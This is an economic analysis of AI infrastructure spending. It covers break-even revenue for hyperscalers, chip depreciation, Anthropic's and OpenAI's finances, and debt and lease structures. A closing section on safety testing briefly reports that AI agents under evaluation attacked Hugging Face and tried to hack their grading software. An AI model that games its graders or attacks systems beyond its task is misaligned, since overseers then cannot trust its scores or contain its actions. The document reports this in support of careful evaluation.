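Market power gives companies a reason to limit capacity, which works against overspending. Suppose the first unit of computing would sell for $100, each further unit lowers the price by $1, and a unit costs $40 to supply. A monopolist would build 30 units. Five competing companies that each considered their own effect on the price would build 50 in total, while companies that ignored it would build 60, the point at which the price equals the cost. In this example, market power among the five cuts investment by a sixth, which would offset part of any overspending caused by the race.

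*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* argues that companies racing to develop better models invest less than would be best for society. A developer has a reason to overinvest because a better model takes business from rivals, but also a reason to underinvest because customers get benefits they don't pay for. In this analysis, the loss to rivals is about three quarters as large as the unpaid benefit to customers, so more investment would be worthwhile. The result depends on a particular model of how customers choose and how companies set prices. Even if it is correct, the companies could still lose money, because the benefits that justify more investment go to their customers.

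Shortages are the strongest evidence that the companies are responding to customers, not just to each other. Google Cloud's backlog of signed but undelivered contracts passed $500 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价* (2026), a Chinese report on Alphabet's July earnings call. If companies were building only out of fear of their rivals, they would more likely have empty data centres than a backlog of orders.

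But a shortage shows that customers want more computing than is available at the current price, and that price may not cover the full cost of supplying it. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent large amounts of computing partly to stay ahead of each other, so a shortage in Amazon's data centres may reflect rivalry between Amazon's customers. As new capacity opens, the price of rented computing should be better evidence of why companies are spending. If it stays high enough to cover the cost of the servers, demand is probably the main reason. If it falls below that and the companies keep raising their budgets, fear of rivals becomes the better explanation.

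## Whether revenue can arrive before the equipment is obsolete

The four explanations of the spending lead to different predictions about revenue. If the companies know their customers well, sales will cover the cost of the servers before the servers wear out. If the boom is a bubble, sales will fall short. In Caballero's model, sales can reach the level needed, but only if investors keep building for long enough. If rivalry drives the spending, customers may buy a lot of AI at prices too low for the companies supplying it to ever recover what they spent.

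### The break-even sum

To recover a cost C in equal yearly amounts over n years, at a discount rate r, an owner needs

yearly cash = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Wachter and Wachter expected the five hyperscalers to spend $755 billion in 2026. To recover that over five years with a 10% annual return, the companies would need about $199 billion of cash a year after paying for power, staff and repairs. If half of revenue is left after those costs (a 50% cash margin), they would need about $398 billion a year in additional revenue from the new equipment. To recover the same spending over four years with a 15% return, they would need about $264 billion of cash a year, or $529 billion of additional revenue.

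| Useful life | Cash needed per year at 10%, $ billion | Cash needed per year at 15%, $ billion | Revenue at 10%, with a 50% margin | Revenue at 15%, with a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 304 | 331 | 607 | 661 |
| 4 years | 238 | 264 | 476 | 529 |
| 5 years | 199 | 225 | 398 | 450 |
| 6 years | 173 | 199 | 347 | 399 |

The revenue needed depends as much on the margin as on the equipment's life. With a five-year life at 10%, a margin of 70% would lower the revenue needed from $398 billion to $285 billion, and a margin of 30% would raise it to $664 billion.

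The table overstates the cash needed in one respect, because it treats buildings and power connections as if they wore out with the chips. Buildings and power connections make up about 32% of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* cites a higher long-lived share of 40% from the consultancy McKinsey, with 25% for power and cooling and 15% for construction. If 32% of the $755 billion lasts 20 years and the rest lasts five, the cash needed at 10% falls from $199 billion to about $164 billion a year. With McKinsey's split, it falls to about $155 billion.

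These sums cover a single year's purchases, and the companies are buying more each year. If each year's equipment starts earning the following year and has to break even at 10% with a 50% margin, the revenue needed builds up quickly.

| Year | Revenue needed if everything lasts five years, $ billion | Revenue needed if 32% lasts 20 years, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 119 | 98 |
| 2026 | 320 | 264 |
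| 2027 | 719 | 592 |
| 2028 | 1,294 | 1,066 |

The 2028 row depends on Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027, and all four rows count everything the five companies bought since the start of 2024, including Amazon's warehouses, as AI equipment. The pattern would still hold after large corrections. Revenue has to more than double in 2027 and nearly double again in 2028.

### What customers pay the developers

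Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures give the clearest view of demand because neither company has any business outside AI. Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public share sale on 26 October and added third-quarter results on 2 November in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Rijo (2026) compares those results with the earlier ones in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

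| Anthropic, 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Operating result, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | −1.7 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | +1.0 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic's net loss for the same nine months was $104 billion, but almost none of it came from selling AI. The company had raised money with notes that investors can exchange for shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of what it owed the noteholders, and accounting rules record that increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash flow for the first half of the year at plus $3.9 billion, although Anthropic reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the same period.

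The third-quarter operating loss also includes a charge that took no cash, $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations to charity. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that with stock-based pay left out as well, the margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. Stock-based pay is a real cost to existing shareholders, so the $1.4 billion is the fairer figure.

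The other cause of the loss was $5.0 billion of computing that Anthropic rented at short notice, which the company says costs significantly more than computing under its multi-year contracts. This was a cash cost of serving customers and training models, so leaving it out would make the business look better than it is. The cost may shrink as long-term capacity becomes available.

OpenAI is in a much weaker position. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost 50% more than in the second quarter, but its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026) noted that this loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. With stock pay included, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for each dollar of revenue, while Anthropic lost about 3 cents.

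In *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, Stanford economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) estimate that Anthropic lost $1.76 and OpenAI $1.60 per dollar of revenue in 2025. They note that Uber's losses in 2016 were less than half as large relative to its sales, and treat the developers' losses as further evidence of a bubble. Anthropic's accounts for 2026, which appeared a few weeks later, weaken that part of their case considerably. The accounts show that a frontier developer can come close to covering its costs, including training, but not that the companies renting it computing capacity can cover theirs.

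Anthropic and OpenAI are both growing fast. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $71 billion in late September to $81 billion at the end of October (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of September. Their combined revenue was $27 billion in the third quarter, up 48% on the second. If it kept growing at that rate, the two companies would take in about $470 billion in 2027, or about $240 billion at half that rate. Anthropic's own quarterly growth has already slowed from 144% to 47%, and the company warns investors in its prospectus not to expect comparable rates in future.

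### Counting each dollar once

The developers pay much of their revenue to the cloud companies as rent, so the two totals overlap. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure made up more than half of Anthropic's $34.5 billion of expenses in the first nine months of 2026. That is more than $17 billion, much of it for computing rented from cloud companies.

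The developers' totals aren't quite comparable with each other either. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of its partner sales. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for a model and the cloud company keeps $20, the first method gives $100 of revenue and the second gives $80.

Excluding stock compensation, OpenAI spent about $2.09 in the third quarter for every dollar its customers paid. Investors who hope AI will be profitable covered the difference, so part of what a cloud company earns from OpenAI comes from them rather than from OpenAI's customers.

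Alphabet's spending of roughly $200 billion in 2026 has to generate about $53 billion of cash a year to break even over five years at a 10% discount rate. Google Cloud's operating profit of $11.1 billion in the third quarter comes to about $44 billion a year, but that profit came from equipment Google had already bought, and some of it came from ordinary cloud services that have little to do with AI. The $53 billion has to come on top of that profit. However, Google Cloud is only part of Alphabet, and some of the new servers will improve search and advertising, where the benefit is real but hard to measure separately.

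*AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) estimates that six large spenders, the five hyperscalers and SpaceX, have earned $277 billion in AI revenue since 2024. Its other figures imply that about $180 billion of this came in 2026. The schedule above required $264–320 billion for that year, so on these numbers revenue is running at about 55% to 70% of the break-even pace.

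### Why the estimates disagree

Bernstein and Cummings's figure that attracted the most attention was the gap of nearly $1 trillion between the $277 billion of revenue and about $1.2 trillion of spending. The gap sounds worse than it is, because a company that buys equipment in 2026 expects to earn most of the money back later. Spending therefore runs far ahead of revenue in any fast buildout, including a successful one. On the five-year schedule above, the five companies would have spent $1,362 billion by the end of 2026 and taken in about $440 billion, leaving a gap of about $920 billion even though every purchase was on course to break even.

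The revenue shortfall is better evidence for their view. On the same schedule, revenue would have reached about $360 billion by the end of September, but they found $277 billion.

Bernstein and Cummings estimate that the six companies need $2.4 trillion of revenue over the next six years to break even on what they have already spent, or $3.8 trillion to match the return on their existing businesses. The companies would need $520–850 billion in the next year alone. With planned spending of $5.7 trillion between 2026 and 2030, the requirement rises to $13.1–18.7 trillion over ten years. The lower end of that range is $2.30 of revenue for each dollar spent. In the five-year sum above, the figure is $2.64, so Bernstein and Cummings's assumptions are not unusually severe.

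Bernstein and Cummings cite a comparison by Callum Williams of *The Economist*, in which analysts' estimates cluster around $2.4–3.0 trillion of additional AI revenue a year by 2030. This is consistent with the break-even calculation, in which $5.7 trillion of equipment, all in use at once, would need about $3.0 trillion a year. But Bernstein and Cummings describe that target as five to six times current revenue on the most generous assumptions, which implies that the industry already earns about $500 billion a year. That is almost three times the $180 billion implied by their own September figures. Much of the disagreement about the gap is therefore about which sales count as AI.

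Goldman Sachs has also found that the hyperscalers' AI revenue is below what they need to break even, Peck reported, but the bank is more optimistic that they will get their money back in the end. Cummings expects trillions of dollars in eventual profits, but not soon enough to justify these investments.

Morgan Stanley's figures seem very different from others for the industry. 李's *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?* summarises the bank's estimates of return on invested capital, a year's after-tax operating profit divided by the money tied up in the business.

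| Business | Revenue per gigawatt per year, $ billion | Return on invested capital |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company renting out chips | 23.0 | 31% |
| Developer selling access to models on its own equipment | 30.4 | 46% |
| Developer selling access to models on rented equipment | 40.5 | 25% |

The bank expects a developer with its own equipment to make $17.9 billion of profit per gigawatt. Dividing that by 46% gives invested capital of about $39 billion, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's construction cost of $41 billion, so the returns appear to be measured against the full original price. By that measure, an asset that lasts five years needs a yearly profit of only 6.4% of its price, before tax, to break even at 10%. A return of 31% could therefore fall a long way before the asset failed to break even.

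These returns depend on customers using the gigawatt and paying the assumed price for it. Morgan Stanley also expects the four largest hyperscalers to expand from about 36 gigawatts in 2025 to 144 in 2028. If all 108 additional gigawatts earned $23 billion a year, the total would be about $2.5 trillion a year, which is within the range that sceptics say the industry needs by 2030. The two sides therefore roughly agree on how much revenue would make the investment worthwhile, but Bernstein and Cummings doubt that enough customers will come in time.

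The bank expects businesses to spend about $812 billion on AI in 2027, or 4% of a market for knowledge work that it values at $20–30 trillion. Revenue of $2.5 trillion would equal 8% to 12.5% of that market, though businesses' share would be smaller if consumers and advertisers paid part of it. Spending on that scale is conceivable, but businesses would have to reach it within a few years, and they would do so only if AI saved them more than it cost.

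### How long a chip earns money

The companies expect their servers to last about five or six years. Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argued in 2025 that one to three years is more realistic. He cited an unnamed Google engineer's estimate that chips running at 60–70% of capacity survive for one or two years, three at most. He also pointed to obsolescence, since Nvidia's GB200 answers users' requests four to five times faster than its H100, the previous generation.

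One anonymous engineer is weak evidence for a claim about hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment. Obsolescence is the more serious argument, but a faster chip doesn't make an older one worthless. Suppose a server does $10 of work an hour and costs $3 an hour to run. If a new generation halves the price of that work, the old server brings in $5 an hour. That is still more than its running cost, so the owner leaves it on, but the cash it produces has fallen from $7 an hour to $2.

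A server can therefore run for six years and never recover its cost. An owner who points to old chips still in use and a critic who calls them obsolete may both be right, because the owner is considering running costs and the critic is considering the purchase price. If the cash from the 2026 purchases fell by 20% a year, the companies would need $284 billion in the first year to break even over five years at 10%, compared with $199 billion a year if the cash stayed level. By the fifth year, the equipment would be producing $116 billion.

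A company can temporarily hide how quickly its equipment is becoming obsolete by spreading the cost over more years. In Kshirsagar's example, Microsoft buys $40 billion of computing hardware and records an expense of $13.3 billion a year if it spreads the cost over three years, or $6.7 billion if it spreads it over six. If the chips last only three years, the rest of the cost still has to appear in the accounts eventually. Kshirsagar thinks the higher early profits help large companies sell AI at low prices and lock customers in, but companies with enough cash could do that under any depreciation schedule.

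Computing is scarce for now. Anthropic probably would not have paid extra for $5 billion of it at short notice if cheaper capacity had been available. While the scarcity lasts, older chips should rent well. But servers bought in 2026 will earn most of their revenue later, when there may be several times as much computing for sale, so current rents are a poor guide to what those servers will earn in 2029.

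### When the same work gets cheaper

Developers keep lowering their prices. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credited part of OpenAI's recovery to aggressive price cuts. At Anthropic, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, but usage grew enough that revenue still rose 47%. With the same usage and no reductions, it would have risen 52%.

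A lower price per task doesn't have to reduce revenue per server. If better software lets a server do five times as much and the price of each task falls by 80%, the server earns what it earned before, provided customers buy five times as many tasks, as they have been doing. But if customers finish automating the work that is easy to automate and stop responding to lower prices, each further improvement reduces revenue, and a data centre that was full needs fewer machines.

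Competition could bring that point closer. Businesses can run open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, without paying the developer. Bernstein and Cummings report that firms have started cutting their AI bills and that the telecoms company AT&T is using more open models. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) reports that even Microsoft was considering offering DeepSeek in one of its products. The title comes from the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry. He expects companies that sell nearly the same product to end up in price wars, with high costs and equipment bought from someone else.

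The comparison with airlines fits the developers well, but it fits the owners of data centres less clearly. A business that leaves Anthropic for an open model stops paying for the model but still has to pay for computers to run the new one, and may rent them from Amazon. The owners lose only if the open model needs much less computing for the same job, or if the developers can no longer pay their leases, which is a real possibility when a tenant is losing more than it earns.

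Marcus's prediction of low or negative margins fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. If the two companies sold the same product, Anthropic couldn't have kept a 15% adjusted margin through a quarter when its main rival was cutting prices. But one quarter is a short test, and Anthropic's margin did fall.

### Whether customers gain enough to keep paying

In September, customers who had already been paying Anthropic a year earlier were paying, as a group, about nine times as much (a net revenue retention of about 900%). More than 1,900 customers had each spent over $1 million in the previous twelve months. Business customers now provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to its president, Greg Brockman.

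Companies don't usually increase their spending on something ninefold if it is useless. But they might do so while experimenting, or because they fear falling behind competitors, and then cut back once their finance departments review the spending. Rapid growth doesn't show which of these is happening, because few of the larger contracts are old enough to have come up for renewal at the new prices.

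Evidence from customers' own accounts is mixed. Morgan Stanley found that about 25% of S&P 500 companies could quantify their benefits from generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 14% a year earlier. But most still could not, and companies that have spent heavily on AI have an incentive to report a measurable benefit.

Yu and colleagues judged that 11% of S&P 500 firms had built AI deeply into their business by 2025 and that another 10% were using it in production. The combined share was 21%, up from 5% in 2022, but two thirds of these firms were in the technology sector. Profit margins dipped as firms began to adopt AI and were higher among those that used it most, forming a J-curve. Revenue per employee was not significantly related to adoption. Yu and colleagues caution that these are only associations, and profitable firms may simply be the ones that can afford to experiment.

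Productivity would be expected to dip before it rises if firms must reorganise before they benefit from AI, as factories had to with electric motors. That delay is bad for the owners of short-lived chips. If most large companies start seriously in 2027 and need three years to adapt, their productivity would rise in 2030, when a server bought in 2026 has a year or two left. They might pay for AI throughout as an investment, but then the hyperscalers' revenue would also depend on their customers' optimism.

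Wider use is still limited. In the Census Bureau survey that Yu and colleagues cite, 19.8% of American businesses were using AI for any purpose in late April 2026, and 23.0% expected to use it within six months. There is much room for growth, but businesses were not predicting a rapid increase.

### What to watch

The most useful number will be the hyperscalers' AI revenue in 2027, excluding money from developers supported by their own investors. Revenue near $600–700 billion would put the hyperscalers roughly on schedule to break even. Revenue of about $360 billion would leave them further behind, even though it would be double the $180 billion implied for 2026. Companies define AI revenue as they like, so an increase that comes from a new definition should count for little.

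Rents for two- and three-year-old chips would settle much of the argument about useful life. The five- and six-year estimates will look sound if those rents fall by less than about 10% a year as new data centres open. If rents halve when a new generation of chips arrives, owners will have little chance of recovering what they paid, however long the old chips keep running.

Anthropic's margin should improve as long-term capacity replaces what it now rents at short notice. If it doesn't, price competition is probably offsetting the savings. OpenAI has to show that its loss is shrinking in dollars, not just as a share of revenue. Customer spending matters most at the second or third renewal, after trial budgets have run out.

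## What the sources of the money reveal

Investors and lenders pay for data centres until revenue from customers covers the cost, and their terms vary widely. Those terms can be better evidence about AI's prospects than the total spent.

Suppose a company needs $100 million for a data centre that will be worth either $300 million or $20 million a year later, with equal odds. Shareholders who put up the money would have $160 million on average, so they should agree. A lender who charges 10% interest would get back $110 million in the good case and $20 million in the bad one, an average of $65 million, so the lender should refuse. The lender would at least break even on average only if the chance of the bad outcome were no more than one in nine.

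If a rich parent company guarantees the loan, the lender gets $110 million either way and only has to judge whether the parent can pay.

### Who loses if AI disappoints

| Source of money | Who bears the loss | What the money is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own cash | Its shareholders | Managers' optimism, or their fear of rivals |
| Venture equity | The fund's investors | Some chance of a very large gain |
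| A hyperscaler's bonds | Shareholders, then bondholders if the whole company fails | The strength of its existing business |
| Private credit | The lending fund, once the borrower's shareholders have lost their stake | A low chance of default, or good collateral |
| Leases and special-purpose companies | Whoever gave the guarantees, then the lenders | Mostly the credit of the tenant or guarantor |

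Hyperscalers have so far paid for most of their AI infrastructure from their own cash flow, according to the Bank of England's *All chips in!*. The managers who decide on this spending know the business best, but they don't need anyone outside the company to agree to it.

AI companies now rely more on outside money. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, and projected that about half of the money would come from outside the companies, mostly as debt. Hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that even Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its buildout. But Google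 can repay its bondholders from search advertising, so they may be right to lend even if the AI servers lose money.

Venture investors accept a high chance of failure. A fund can sensibly buy shares in a company that it thinks has a one in four chance of rising sixfold in value, even if it expects to lose everything otherwise. Investors could therefore have provided the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October, by Mowshowitz's count, while having considerable doubts about the company's success.

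Private credit consists of loans that specialised funds negotiate directly with borrowers and usually hold until repayment. These funds have more reason to worry about failure, unless someone else has promised to cover the losses.

### Keeping debt off the balance sheet

Meta's Hyperion data centre shows how far a company can separate itself from the debt that pays for its buildings. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the campus will draw about two gigawatts and cost around $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion in October 2025. Debt therefore pays for about 90% of the project, while Meta's own debt ratio was about 25%.

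Starting in 2029, Meta will rent the campus on five successive four-year leases, and it can give up all or part of the campus at each renewal. Beignet then sells whatever Meta gives up, and Meta covers any shortfall below an agreed minimum price. Meta will have to either keep paying rent or honor this guarantee, but accounting rules let it leave both off its balance sheet for now.

Beignet pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the extra cost at over $5 billion and thinks Meta accepted it to protect its credit rating and share price. The right to leave is also valuable to a company that doesn't know how much computing it will want in 2033. Lenders were mainly betting on Meta, and Standard & Poor's rated the debt just one notch below Meta's own.

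Such arrangements are common. Van Nieuwerburgh cites the rating agency Moody's, which counted about $970 billion of lease commitments among the hyperscalers, $660 billion of which did not appear on their balance sheets.

Lenders have also been selective about what they finance. Debt typically covers 70–80% of the cost of buildings and power works, while hyperscalers pay for much of the computing equipment themselves. This slightly strengthens the revealed-preference argument, because the companies bear the risk that their chips become obsolete.

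### A deal between Anthropic, Broadcom and outside lenders

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) documents a variant, a deal in which the supplier provides a guarantee instead of cash. The deal pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom.

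1. Anthropic agrees to lease the TPU systems for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, arranges to borrow $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that Apollo manages. It receives the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.
3. AI XPV buys the equipment, which Broadcom supplies, and leases it to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic pays rent, and AI XPV uses the rent to repay its lenders.
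5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. It then covers what is still missing on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

Under ordinary accounting rules, the parties would record the deal roughly as follows.

| Party | Investment or asset | Revenue | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | Loans of up to $34.5 billion | Interest | To supply the money they have promised |
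| AI XPV | The equipment | Rent | The debt |
| Anthropic | The right to use the equipment | None until it sells AI services | Five years of rent |
| Broadcom | None | Sale of the equipment | Up to $29 billion if Anthropic defaults |

Broadcom gets its revenue early but may have to give much of it back. Google also bears some risk, through the data centres that will house the chips. Five projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them, and Google has promised lenders some protection if the tenant, Fluidstack, stops paying rent.

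Amazon's relationship with Anthropic also involves cash. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more. It also offers Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. If Anthropic spends $8 billion of Amazon's money on Amazon's cloud, Amazon records an $8 billion investment and later $8 billion of revenue, though no money has come in from outside. If other investors then value Anthropic more highly, Amazon can also record a gain on its stake.

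### Supplier credit or the same optimism twice

Suppliers, such as carmakers, often lend to their customers, and the car sales are real because buyers repay the loans from their wages. In the late 1990s, equipment makers such as Lucent lent to telecoms start-ups that had few customers of their own, and lost a lot of money when those start-ups failed. The difference is whether the borrower can repay from income that doesn't come from the lender or other investors.

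Anthropic depends much less than OpenAI on investors to pay its suppliers. Its customers paid it $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the $8 billion that Amazon invested over three years. Amazon's investment would cover only about 7% of the $110 billion that Anthropic has agreed to spend with Amazon. OpenAI spends about twice its revenue.

Double counting is still easy, even when the credit is sound. Anthropic forecasts strong sales and orders computing from Amazon. Amazon's backlog grows, so it buys more servers, and its stake in Anthropic rises in value. Someone who cites the order, the servers and the stake as three signs of demand is counting Anthropic's forecast three times. Google Cloud's backlog of just over $500 billion has the same problem. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google, so if the backlog includes all of it, roughly a quarter depends on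 one customer that Google partly owns.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

In September, a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, described a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus that listed at least $518 billion of spending with six partners. A month later, Mowshowitz put the commitments in the public filing at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave $542–567 billion for the same filing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gave at least $475 billion for cloud computing and up to $750 billion including chip leases.

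The table combines these accounts with figures from the amended filing of 2 November, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Commitment | September draft | October and November filings |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 111 | 121 |
| Amazon | 110 | 110 |
| Microsoft | 31 | 45 |
| xAI and its owner, SpaceX | up to 85 | up to 121 |
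| Equipment leases linked to Broadcom | 161 | 161 (carried over) |
| AMD | 20 | 20 (carried over) |
| Other cloud companies, including Nscale and Lambda | not listed | about 85 |
| Leases for Anthropic's own data centres | not listed | 125 |
| Total | 518 | about 788 |

Larger deals with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX therefore account for about $60 billion of the increase, and the two new rows for about $210 billion. Anthropic only began signing leases for its own data centres around the end of September. The $210 billion figure is approximate because some of those leases may overlap with the Broadcom figure, and the AMD deal may be among the other cloud contracts. An amendment on 10 November put all purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

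Anthropic can't cancel most of its spending commitments. In the September draft, the Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom commitments came to $414 billion, or 80% of the total. If Anthropic uses less than it promised, it must pay Google and Amazon the difference. It can leave the Microsoft contract only if Microsoft seriously breaks the terms, and the Broadcom leases only after a default.

The xAI deals are much more flexible. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Leaving would cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion in further payments, but SpaceX could also withdraw the capacity when Anthropic needed it.

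Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, equal to about 87% of the $81 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic reported for the end of October. A total of $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030, with payments averaging about $117 billion a year after the first year.

Anthropic had $131 billion in cash in October, by Mowshowitz's count. Anthropic (2026) announced in November that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion before fees. Together, the cash and the share sale would cover roughly half of what it owes by the end of 2030.

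In June, Anthropic's customers were under contract for about $10.8 billion of future services, Kahn reported, and many could leave with little or no notice. Anthropic had committed more than $80 to its suppliers for every dollar its customers had committed to it, which is one reason it may feel pressure to keep releasing products. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a slow-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. But Anthropic has since signed the SpaceX contracts and the leases for its own data centres.

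### Share prices and loan prices

Aldasoro and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements in January 2026, found that the confidence in AI reflected in share prices did not appear in the price of loans. Private credit funds had more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI companies, or nearly 8% of their lending, up from almost nothing. Confident lenders should charge AI companies less than other borrowers, but the funds charged them 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 points for others. The loans were also similar in length and about as likely to have collateral.

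Lenders treated AI companies as ordinary risks, while shareholders paid prices that only exceptional profits would justify. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating future cash flows.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that shareholders profit from the best outcomes and lenders don't. But great uncertainty should also make lenders charge more, so this explains only part of the gap. More importantly, the two prices come from different companies. The loans averaged $169 million and went to firms that a database classed as AI, big data or cloud technology, while the high share prices belong largely to very large companies that seldom need such loans. The gap is a reason to ask whether private lenders are being careful enough, but it doesn't show that Microsoft's shares are too expensive.

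### How far the big companies' cash protects everyone else

Unlike the telecoms companies that failed after 2000, today's leading spenders have very profitable businesses outside AI and investment-grade credit ratings, and they have historically carried less debt than other companies. If Alphabet's AI investments disappointed, it could cut its orders and repay its bonds from advertising revenue. This is a strong reason to expect bondholders to be repaid, even if shareholders don't earn a good return.

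Companies further along the chain are less protected. Fluidstack and the developers building its data centres don't have Alphabet's income, and one of their projects, Lake Mariner, pays 7.75% interest even with Google's support. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that complex financing spreads risk among pension funds, property investors and private lenders without reducing it. Shares in data-centre property companies used to move about half as much as the stock market and now move about as much, so they no longer offer the safety investors expect from infrastructure.

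In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one place was increasingly likely to spread. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the Bank put the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. Much of that falls due over many years, and the total isn't a forecast of losses. But Van Nieuwerburgh notes that capital expenditure is absorbing a growing share of the five largest hyperscalers' operating cash flow. That leaves them less cash to cover losses elsewhere.

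The same few companies back many of these deals, and cash that a company uses to cover one loss can't cover another. If demand for AI fell sharply, Google could lose money on its own servers, its stake in Anthropic and its rent guarantees at the same time.

### What lenders would accept without a guarantee

The Anthropic chip deal allows a rough estimate of how likely lenders think a default is. They accepted 5.75% on the largest part of the debt guaranteed by Broadcom, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. If the lenders without a guarantee would lose everything in a default, the extra 2.75 points would compensate them for a default risk of about 2.5% a year, or 12% over the five-year lease. If they would recover half, the extra interest would cover a risk of about 5% a year, or 23% over the lease.

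The lenders probably expect a lower chance of default than this, because they also want to be paid for taking risks and the unguaranteed debt is last in line for repayment. They evidently don't think Anthropic is likely to collapse soon, but they lent only 13% of the $34.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee.

Share buyers took a more optimistic view, or at least paid for a larger possible gain. They valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Their money also makes the loans safer, because Anthropic can use it to pay rent for years. Lenders can therefore be right to expect repayment even if the chips never earn a return.

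If lenders are becoming more confident in Anthropic itself, they should accept a smaller guaranteed share in later deals without charging more for the unguaranteed part. A preliminary $36 billion follow-on deal uses the same structure, with senior debt that still relies on Broadcom's credit, according to Forkast.

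## How competition can shorten safety assessment

The companies that owe these payments also decide when their models are safe enough to release. Before releasing a model, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) tests whether the model could do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. It also tests how the model behaves when working unsupervised and whether users can get past the safeguards against misuse. Developers usually report the results in a system card, published with the model. Many also publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangers require which safeguards.

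In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should advance more slowly, so that they have enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators have time to confirm that they are.

### What takes time

More money can speed up some safety testing, because a developer can run thousands of automated tests at once on extra machines. Other steps have to happen in order. Outside testers need a nearly finished model, and people trying to break its safeguards need time to think of new approaches. If they find a serious fault, the developer has to fix it and then rerun at least some of the earlier tests, because the fix changes the model.

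Suppose a round of outside testing takes two weeks, a repair takes one week, and each round has an even chance of finding a serious fault. A developer that keeps testing until a round finds no serious fault needs two rounds and one repair on average, or five weeks. A developer that repairs any fault found in the first round and releases without testing again needs two and a half weeks on average, but a quarter of its models will be released with a serious fault that another round would have found.

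In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack into the software that graded them. Evaluators of such systems also have to check how a model got its score, which takes longer than reading the score. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees, and to examine both the finished models and how companies train them.

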